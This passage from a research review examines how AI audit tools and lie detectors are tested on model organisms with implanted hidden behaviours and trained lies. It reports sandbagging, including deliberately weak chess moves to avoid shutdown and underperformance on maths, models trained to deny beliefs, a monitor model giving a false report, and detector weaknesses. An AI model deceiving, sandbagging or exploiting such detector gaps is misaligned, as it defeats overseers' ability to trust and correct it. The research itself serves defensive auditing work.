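| Sandbagging game, final round | 2 | 3 | 3, then 2 |
| Saboteur audit | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Matched pairs | 5 | 5 | No cut-off set |

Researchers would need to test at least 59 independent clean models, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that an audit's false positive rate is below 5%. For a rate below 1%, they would need 299. These numbers are large but achievable with fine-tuned copies, since AuditBench already has 56 models. However, tests on copies of one base model would provide little evidence about false alarms on others.

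Clean models should go through similar training to the models with hidden behaviours. If only the models with hidden behaviours are fine-tuned, a tool could separate the two groups by detecting fine-tuning. Researchers could make better controls with AuditBench's recipe by training copies of Llama on ordinary conversations alone, or on harmless habits, and then giving them the same training against confession.

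Researchers would still have to check that the clean models behave honestly. In the saboteur audit, one of the two benign models gave a plainly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, though nobody had trained it to do so. An auditor who flagged that model would have been wrong about its training but right that it had behaved dishonestly.

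## How the method of implanting a behaviour changes the result

Researchers can check whether an audit tool merely detects fine-tuning by running it on clean models that have gone through similar training. This doesn't test whether the tool would still find a behaviour that a model had acquired in some other way, so they also implant the same behaviour by several methods and compare the tool's readings.

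### Traces of narrow training

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly every training text concerns the behaviour being implanted. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some gave bad medical or financial advice, and others kept a word secret.

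The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, which had nothing to do with the behaviour. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged over the passages:

d = average of (fine-tuned activations − original activations)

The content of d pointed clearly towards the training topic. When the researchers translated d into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most revealing position were relevant to that topic, depending on the model and the kind of training. If training on false cake-baking advice changed only how a model handles text about cakes, d would contain little about baking.

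They also steered the fine-tuned model with d while it answered 20 everyday prompts. The answers came to resemble the training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false baking facts began to describe a method for making cakes.

An AI agent, GPT-5, then tried to work out what each model had learned. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad topic, and higher scores required specific details. One version of the agent could only chat with the two models, while the other also saw the translated words and the steered answers.

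| Agent's evidence | Models with a score of 2 or more | Models with a score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

This strong detection result casts doubt on narrowly trained models as test cases, because ordinary chat training, which uses far more varied data, left little or no trace that the same method could read. A tool could therefore do well on such model organisms but miss a behaviour that emerged during broad training.

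Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes improves the model's predictions on all of them. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along the direction d with the original model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The result for the third, Gemma, was unclear because replacing other directions disrupted it too.

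Mixing one ordinary text into the training data for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a score above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably a small version of Llama, so part of the improvement in realism may have come from the behaviour being weaker.

Mixing may also make a trace undetectable with one tool but leave it detectable with another. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens instead of their activations. The method lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, then counts which ones recur across many unrelated passages. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio tested, up to two ordinary texts per fine-tuning text.

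The researchers also applied the technique to the Llama replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 biases and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The researchers had the list of biases when they matched tokens to biases, so an auditor without it might have recognised fewer.

### One behaviour, seven training methods

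To separate the effect of a training method from the strength of the behaviour, researchers need models that show the behaviour equally often. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes 54 models built for this purpose. They are based on two open models with about a billion weights each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and cover three harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

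Six of the seven training methods modified a finished model. The researchers trained it on transcripts, on synthetic documents, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They tried each of these three methods with relevant data alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, was meant to better resemble how a model might pick up a habit by accident. The researchers changed or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 answer pairs in OLMo's normal DPO training, then reran that whole stage. The integrated submarine model was trained on 385,283 examples, compared with 368 for the model given DPO on submarine data alone.

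The team adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, until the versions of each behaviour roughly matched. They also checked that a language model couldn't identify the behaviour from answers to unrelated prompts. It often could identify the behaviour in the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so the team left those models out of the main comparison.

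The researchers then applied four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' readings were too close to the noise to be useful. With the other three tools, excluding readings within the noise, the most readable version of a behaviour scored 1.2 to 20.4 times as high as the least readable.

The gap was widest in the logit lens readings for submarines. The last column below gives the average total probability the lens assigned to submarine-related words at the best of three layers.

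| Training method | Military prompts that led to submarines | Logit lens reading |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO on a finished model, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| DPO on a finished model, relevant data only | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, relevant data only | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The model that mentioned submarines most often was the hardest to read. Integrated DPO also produced the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering for every behaviour and base model tested. But the logit lens gave the integrated Italian-food model the highest reading of the seven OLMo versions, so no implanting method was the hardest for every tool.

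Other choices mattered too:

- **Mixing.** Adding unrelated data lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in four comparisons and raised it in two. Minder and colleagues had found a consistent reduction.
- **Source of the data.** Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were consistently harder to read than those trained on examples adapted from an existing dataset.
- **Base model.** Switching from OLMo to Gemma kept a similar ranking of training methods in two of four comparisons and changed it substantially in the other two.
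- **Order of the data.** Shuffling the training examples made little difference, although the team tested this only on the baking models, which were hard to read anyway.

The tools also relied heavily on subtracting an earlier version of the model. For the most readable submarine model, the logit lens reading at the same layer was 0.687 with the subtraction and about 0.00001 without it. An outside auditor of a commercial model may not have a suitable earlier version.

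These were very small models with harmless habits, so the exact ratios may not apply to larger models that conceal a goal. The variation is still a problem for any benchmark that relies on one training method, because the behaviour itself does not explain it.

### The main direction of a weight change

The results for larger models also depend on how the behaviour was implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues found that AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. The difference is much larger with a method that examines changes in the weights.

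Fine-tuning changes each of a model's weight matrices by some amount, ΔW. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits that change into a sum of simple patterns, in order of strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here σ₁ is the strength of the first pattern, v₁ is the input direction it responds to and u₁ is the output direction it affects. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes keeping only the first pattern in each matrix and adding it to the original model's weights. The researchers hoped that the strongest pattern would contain the implanted behaviour and that the weaker ones would contain the effects of the training against confession.

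They had some reason to expect this, because one pattern dominated most of the matrices they examined. The stable rank, a standard measure of this dominance, is the sum of the patterns' squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. For strengths of 10, 4 and 2, it is 120 / 100 = 1.2. Most of the matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

The researchers put 15 general questions inviting confession to each of the 56 simplified models, and GPT-5 made ten guesses at the implanted behaviour from the answers. It named the behaviour in 85–98% of audits of models trained on documents, but in only 18–38% of audits of models trained on transcripts. In one example, the full model gave a bland answer about hedging too much, while the simplified model said it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations. That was close to its real habit of giving Anthropic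 researchers only positive feedback.

One likely reason for the gap is that the documents describe the behaviour in words, so the model learns to describe itself. Before any training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed more than five times as often as those trained on transcripts. The weight changes in the document-trained models were also more concentrated in a single pattern.

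The method may suit AuditBench particularly well because each model has only one hidden behaviour. On the reward-model auditing game, keeping one pattern revealed none of the 52 biases, and keeping two or three patterns revealed three biases. Some of the method's advantage over AuditBench's own tools may also come from GPT-5, since Sheshadri and colleagues used a different investigator. The choice of investigator can't explain the gap between documents and transcripts, because GPT-5 investigated both.

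*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds a black-box method that amplifies differences between the fine-tuned model's word predictions and those of a reference model. The method performed about as well as the SVD method, and also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the original model. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports detecting near-perfectly when a model is using a backdoor, by checking whether the model's activations align with the strongest patterns in the weight change.

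### What a cut-off may be measuring

Narrowly trained models have both a hidden behaviour and the marks of narrow training, so a metric can score well by detecting either. Calibrating BIS involved a similar confound, because the volunteers lost muscle tone and consciousness together.

A cut-off calibrated on models trained one way could miss models trained another way. Suppose a researcher calibrates the logit lens using only the submarine models trained on unmixed transcripts, which give readings of about 0.69, and clean models, which give readings of about 0. A cut-off halfway between them, at 0.34, would separate the two groups perfectly but miss all four of the other submarine models in the table, although they bring up submarines just as often.

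Lowering the cut-off to 0.03 would catch all five. But it would miss all 14 OLMo models that the study lists with the baking and Italian-food behaviours, whose highest reading was 0.024. Those behaviours appeared less often than submarines did, so the training method is only part of the reason for the low readings.

As with spectrum bias, adding more models made the same way would not fix the first cut-off. A better check would be to set the cut-off on models from several recipes and then measure its accuracy on a held-out recipe.

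### Making model organisms more realistic

**Training the behaviour in earlier.** Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then turn it into an assistant through further stages called post-training. Adding a behaviour before post-training should be more realistic, but it normally means repeating all of post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, propose a shortcut called grafting. They train the early version of the model on synthetic documents, record how its weights change, and add the same change to the finished assistant.

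Grafting was compared with the usual method on four AuditBench behaviours. Synthetic documents often mention invented companies, and models trained on them in the usual way start to treat unrelated fictional things as real. A version of Qwen trained this way gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% for the unmodified model. Grafting also did less damage to the consistency of the models' preferences.

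However, grafting sometimes produced a weaker behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama's scores averaged 43 after grafting and 75 after the usual method, though the gap nearly disappeared once the researchers had trained the models to conceal the behaviour. These measurements show that grafting causes fewer side effects, but not whether a grafted behaviour is harder to detect with audit tools. The best evidence on that comes from integrated DPO. Szablewski and colleagues expect even earlier training to make detection harder, but they have not tested this.

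Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training set as possible without losing the behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. Wang's team trained models to show biases in medical questions, such as suggesting lower doses for Asian patients. Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

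The two recommendations can be reconciled. The medical models had almost no readable activation trace before the extra data was mixed in, so there was little for the data to remove. Researchers could check for a readable trace first and add the extra data only if they find one.

Wang and colleagues prefer to move the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained)

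One model was biased towards aggressive treatment for young patients. The bias appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but fell below the team's threshold at q = 0.6. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style moved back towards those of the original model.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, might produce more realistic hidden behaviours than imitation does, because developers use it to train their commercial models. This remedy has the least evidence. Szablewski and colleagues list it among the training stages they have not tested. Anthropic used it for the original auditing-game model and the open replica's developers did not, but the two models also have different base models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

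Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made with different training methods, data and base models, with the behaviour equally frequent in each model. Their own results are the main evidence for this advice, since a benchmark built on any one of their seven methods would have ranked the tools' successes differently. Following the advice doesn't require knowing which combination is the most realistic.

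Even a varied set of implanting methods might not cover what happens in ordinary training. Kane and colleagues therefore also applied their limited-parameter method to behaviours that nobody had implanted, including Gemma's tendency to express apparent distress over a long conversation and a Qwen model's habit of claiming to have run code when it had no way to. Such cases avoid the artefacts of deliberate implanting, but researchers can use them only after noticing the behaviour some other way, so a collection of them will tend to omit the best-hidden behaviours.

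### What easy models can rule out

Models whose implanted behaviour is unrealistically easy to detect could still be useful for rejecting bad tools. If a tool can't find a behaviour that leaves strong traces, it seems unlikely to find one that leaves faint traces. Researchers could use the easy models as a first test and save the realistic ones for tools that pass.

The evidence is against this reasoning's assumption that a model which is easy for one tool is easy for the others. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of the OLMo models from the *Lottery* suite and found that the logit lens revealed the behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). The damage from crude training can apparently hide a behaviour as well as expose it.

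Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 80 models from another collection, each with a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. The original makers had trained these models to answer only yes or no. Some had lost so much ability to converse that they gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, which would make a tool that relies on explanations look useless. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with DPO, the logit lens improved most on those that had regained the most knowledge and conversational ability.

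These are correlations, and they are not always in the same direction. Among the medical models, those with a racial bias were easier to read when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while those with a gender bias were harder to read when they had kept more of their conversational ability.

Failure on one recipe is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a tool. Someone who tried the SVD method only on AuditBench's transcript models would probably have rejected it, even though its results on the document models alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. The case for rejecting a tool is much stronger if it fails on several recipes, using models that can still converse and reason normally.

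## Lie and deception detectors tested on labelled falsehoods

A lie detector has to sort a model's individual statements into lies and honest ones, whereas an audit tool passes its test if it finds the behaviour that researchers trained into a model. To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they have already labelled, and the right label depends on what the model believed when it made each statement.

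The easiest way to get labelled falsehoods is to tell a model to be dishonest, give it a role that calls for dishonesty, or pressure it to say something false. Detectors often do well on these falsehoods but much worse on lies that models learned to tell during training. Some of the requested falsehoods may also not be lies.

### Training a probe and setting its cut-off

Several later studies use a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, often calling it the "Apollo probe". It is trained on pairs of conversations in which the model makes the same true statement, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to be dishonest. In the version used in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), for example, the user tells the model to provide either accurate or false information, and the reply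 in both cases is that the world's largest mammal is the blue whale.

The two replies are identical, so the probe can't separate them by wording and has to use whatever the instruction changed in the activations. That could be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the instruction.

Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe by cutting off the end of each statement and training a linear classifier on the activations for the last five remaining tokens. The probe scores a new answer by averaging its scores for each token. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of answers to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions.

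The released code made an error in this last step, using the top 1% of single tokens instead of the top 1% of answers. Correcting the error lowered the probe's sensitivity on a role-play dataset from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Such a small change could matter. Suppose, for example, that the ordinary text consists of 980 answers of 200 tokens each and 20 answers of 10 tokens each, and that the short answers score highest. The top 1% of tokens is about 1,960 tokens, but the short answers contain only 200 in total. The cut-off could therefore be well below their scores, and the probe would flag all 20, a false positive rate of 2%. Setting the cut-off at the top 1% of answers instead would raise it, so the probe would flag only 10 of them but would also miss some lies.

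The share of falsifications a probe catches can depend heavily on the permitted false positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for detecting when an AI agent falsifies something in its work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of falsifications at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, recorded while GLM processed transcripts of the agents' work. The probe therefore measured how GLM represents apparent falsification, not Gemini's internal state.

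### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Detectors often score highly when the test lies resemble the training lies. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Their probes distinguished the two with over 90% accuracy in the best cases, but did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers doubted that arguing for the wrong answers was true deception, since the models were largely doing what the prompts asked.

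Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether lie detectors work on types of lies they weren't trained on. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. In one, a model is told that it will be shut down if its chess rating exceeds 1,200, and it then chooses a weaker move. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to say whether they had just lied, then tested them on the other half.

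The training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types it covered, but the models reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training on one kind of denied ability helped with the chess lies, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without this training when the researchers asked it about its own lies.

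Anthropic's 2025 tests also found that asking a model whether its own statements are lies works well. The tests covered five settings where models make statements they believe to be false. According to a summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, models classified their own statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, and general honesty training raised their honesty from 27% to 65%. Cooney and colleagues note that activation probes performed poorly on one of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model that identifies its own lies when asked separately is not keeping up a consistent deception, so these lies may be easier to detect than those of a consistently deceptive model.

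Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers prompted lies and lies instilled by training. Kretschmar and colleagues used it to test Apollo-style probes and a black-box method of asking the model unrelated follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues report that both detectors had a balanced accuracy close to 0.5 in many of the benchmark's settings.

A probe can also do worse than chance. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest, describes tests of five linear probes. Each gave significantly inverted results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, tending to rate honest statements as more deceptive than lies.

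### Whether the falsehoods are lies

A detector's low score could mean that the detector failed or that the labels were wrong. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often can't tell which. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Developers can find and correct habits such as flattery by watching how a model behaves, but a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever it thinks they are watching.

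Conditioned reflexes are one source of doubtful labels. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues later reported that simple probes could catch these "sleeper agents". They built one by asking a model whether it was a helpful AI and taking the difference between its activations for "yes" and for "no". Smith and colleagues think this follow-up work suggests that the models had learned a reflex and had no plan to mislead.

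If so, success on these models is little evidence that a probe would catch a planned deception. The test could also underrate a detector. A perfect detector of strategic deception might correctly not flag a model that misbehaves by reflex, and the test would count this as a miss.

Role-play causes a different problem, because a false statement made in character may not be a lie. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face calm, as if writing a story. MASK's procedure would label the answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have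 been writing a lying character, as a novelist does, without lying to the user.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Telling Gemini that it was Qwen seemed to do this. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so obedience alone does not explain the result. Many researchers label a statement a lie when it contradicts what the model said under a neutral prompt. That label is wrong if the new prompt changed the model's belief, because the model was then honest both times.

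Hopkins and colleagues started with that method, then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case. About 25% of the labels changed, including 46% of those for self-sycophancy, which tests whether models judge a message differently when it appears to be their own. Some of the original "lies" were probably random changes of answer.

Liars' Bench has a similar difficulty in one setting, where the user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a biological weapon. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless prompts. In an earlier version of this test, Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so it may not have been trying to deceive the user.

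Cooney and colleagues had another model check the supposedly correct answers for the Llama examples in this setting. It disagreed in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant that the label should be reversed, a perfect detector would have a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.87, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The checking model also makes mistakes, so this is only a rough illustration for one setting.

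### What probes learn from instructed lies

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, even if it suited the character the model was playing. They chose this definition because a user can come away with the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role.

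The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered questions as itself and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers then tested linear probes built with earlier methods. In the first test, every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary prompt, so the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. They therefore ran a second test with both the true and false answers placed after the character's prompt.

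They also checked whether the probes confused truth with obedience. In this test, the model receives a sum and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer is given without brackets and the wrong answer with them. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than correct ones.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
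|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| One yes/no pair about being helpful (MacDiarmid) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Facts, including answers that disobey an instruction (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

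The probe trained on "Did you lie?" looks good until both answers follow the same prompt, and then it ranks most pairs the wrong way round. In a separate test with characters who privately held false beliefs, it scored 0.993 for telling true answers from false ones, so tracking the character's beliefs does not seem to explain the reversal. Its failure on the obedience test suggests that it may instead be detecting whether the speaker does what it should, which usually goes together with honesty in the training data and in ordinary chat.

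This is the same kind of fault as the bispectral index's reliance on muscle activity. Von Klinski and colleagues removed it by adding questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so that the model had to disobey the prompt to answer truthfully. More training examples like the original ones would not have removed it.

The researchers' own probe unsurprisingly scored perfectly on the obedience test, because they designed its training data with that confusion in mind. The result for the characters is stronger evidence. Probes may still be confused in ways that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for known confusions almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The researchers had also inserted the true answers in that test, so the test measures whether a probe recognises a false statement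 more than whether it detects a decision to lie.

### Five proposed ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to test detectors despite the shortage of good labels. They think all five are useful but none is sufficient.

Researchers could ignore intent and look for any statement that the model believes to be false. Examples of these are much easier to collect than examples of intentional deception, and an interrogator could use the detector on a model's answers to follow-up questions. But the labels still depend on what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs remain a problem. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that a model can mislead without saying anything false. A falsehood detector would miss this unless further questions forced the model to lie.

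A probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but they argue that nobody could confirm it without examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want confirmation before delaying a release because of a probe. More recent results give less reason to expect it, since detectors have often failed to generalise from one simple kind of lie to another.

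Researchers could look for models that deceive without having been built to do so for an experiment. Agents are especially useful because their actions may contradict what they say. However, natural cases of deception have more possible explanations than constructed ones, and many may turn out to be reflexive rather than deliberate.

Casademunt and colleagues took this approach with Chinese models that censor political topics. Qwen3 models usually give false or evasive answers about subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly, so they have the relevant knowledge. The researchers selected 90 test questions from a larger set generated by GPT-5.2, and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts. Asking a Qwen model to judge its own answer, presented as another model's, worked nearly as well as using an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated statements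 were almost as good for the smaller of two Qwen models, but worse for the larger one.

These falsehoods come from commercial training, which is an advantage, but their labels are uncertain. The model's occasional correct answers show that it has the knowledge, but not that it is aware of contradicting that knowledge when it answers falsely. The researchers also excluded answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it removes borderline cases and risks the spectrum bias seen in medical tests.

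A researcher could fine-tune a model to believe something and then to deny it. But fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so the researcher still has to check what it believes, which becomes harder as the model gets better at hiding the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says, such as a belief about the user's gender.

Researchers can label a model's lies by reading the chain of thought that many models write before answering. If the reasoning contains a plan to deceive, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for the models they discuss. But every lie in a dataset labelled this way comes with a written plan, so a detector could succeed by detecting the plan rather than the lie itself. A more capable model might also deceive without writing a plan, and researchers would then label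 its lies as honest.

### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues combined the last two approaches. In their survey of existing organisms, the makers of three of the seven families had checked only behaviour. Others had offered evidence of belief, but a learned habit could also explain it. A model that gives good hints about a secret word, for example, might have learned which hints to give without representing the word. The evidence was strongest for models that assume the user is a man or a woman, but the original version meant to assume a woman still assumed a man in 23% of new situations.

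The base model adds to the problem, because many model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't good at describing itself. In Cooney and colleagues' three sets of yes/no questions, the unmodified model falsely confessed to things such as hidden goals on 17% to 27% of questions. A confession from a model organism built on Llama is therefore weaker evidence of what it believes than it appears to be.

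The team built 13 new organisms from two more capable models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They used seven designs: four behaviours adapted from AuditBench, two beliefs about the user's gender, and deliberately poor performance on maths questions in English. There are 13 organisms rather than 14 because one design did not produce lying consistently enough on Qwen 3.5.

To build each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the secret and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its answers. They collected responses to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and removed any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. They then trained the model on the remaining responses without the instructions. The finished model might reason that it knows the user is female but should deny it, and then tell the user it has no information about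 their gender.

The researchers had trained the reasoning too, so it could have been another learned habit. To check, they tested some of the organisms on unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant but not mentioned. The gender models acted on their belief in most cases, and the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, including maths puzzles disguised as a job interview.

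The team tested four detectors on the organisms' answers to direct questions about their secrets, along with control questions about behaviours they did not have:

- **The Apollo probe**, trained separately for each model.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe**, which asks the model whether it lied and uses the activations at its yes or no.
- **The unrelated-questions detector**, which asks 50 irrelevant yes/no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours yes.
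- **The reasoning judge**, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, then rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

For comparison, they also tested prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and drew from 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general measure of capability.

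That encouraging trend did not hold for the trained organisms. The table shows median results for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

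Part of the Apollo probe's failure seems to come from its cut-off. The AUROC of 0.75 means that lies tended to score higher than honest answers, but the balanced accuracy of 0.52 shows that the cut-off barely separated them. The cut-off was set on everyday instructions and was apparently in the wrong place for questions about a model's secrets. The researchers could use their labels to choose a better one for these organisms, but an auditor examining a model with an unknown secret would have no such labels.

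To test whether training had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender instructions to an unmodified Qwen model as a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were again close to chance, so they detected this kind of lie poorly whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model. Fine-tuning therefore probably caused its lower score on the trained models, although this comparison covers only the gender secret.

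### Why the reasoning judge did better

The judge, which reads the model's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. The main reason for caution is that the training data included only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. This selection favours a judge that reads the reasoning over detectors that don't.

The judge's results on prompted lies show how much it depends on written reasoning. It scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen models used to make the organisms, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which do not normally write out their reasoning first. A judge that sees only an answer can often tell that it is false, but not whether the model knew it was. The 0.82 score is therefore good evidence that a judge can catch lies that a model discusses in its reasoning, but almost no evidence about its ability to catch other lies.

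Selection may have helped the probes as well. They used activations from the final answer, which depend on everything the model has already written, including any statement that it knows the truth and should deny it. Lies might be even harder for a probe to detect when the model hasn't written such a statement.

### The circularity of verifying beliefs

The problem goes beyond written reasoning. Verifying a belief is a form of lie detection, so the reference population can include only lies that researchers can detect in the model's reasoning, in its behaviour on another task, or after removing the pressure to lie. They would label a lie that left no such evidence as honest or exclude it from the study.

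PCI's calibration has a similar restriction. Researchers counted unresponsive volunteers as conscious only if they later described an experience, so that group excluded anyone whose experience left no memory. The restriction is probably less serious for PCI than for lie detectors. Volunteers had no reason to hide their dreams, and PCI does not depend on the speech they used to report them. Patients who never recover speech cannot report because of their injuries, which need not make their experience any harder for PCI to detect. A model's lie, however, may escape verification because the model hides it well, which could also prevent the detector from catching it.

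Researchers can reduce the problem by verifying a model's beliefs through one channel and testing detectors on another. For instance, they could use the grammar of a French translation to establish what a model believes about the user's gender, then test a probe on the model's denials. The detector then doesn't see the evidence used to label the lie. Lies verified this way may still be easier to detect than lies in general, because a belief that shows in one place may be more likely to show in others. Cooney and colleagues say that nobody knows how strong this effect is. To measure it, researchers would need to compare detectors' performance on lies they can verify in several ways with performance on lies they can verify in only one.

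### A weak hope and a strong hope

The importance of this circularity depends on what a lie detector is used for. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope, in which a detector is one of many tools for auditing a model. It could help even if it only detected something that often accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, because auditors would investigate its alarms in other ways. Researchers can test this use on a model organism they know behaves badly, without proving what it believes.

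The ambitious hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance the model believes it has a particular goal. Such claims would be valuable because a single harmful action may be a mistake, whereas a goal the model knows it has could lead to further attempts. A developer might rely on them when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

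Detectors of this kind still fall short of the strong hope. The best one, a probe that uses a single layer and does not read the reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies from GLM 5.1, a capable open model. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.91, and an auditor initially put the chance that a model's denial of a goal was a lie at 50%, the absence of an alarm would lower that chance to 9%, still above the 5% limit. With the 0.65 that the Did-You-Lie probe achieved on trained lies, the chance would fall only to 35%.

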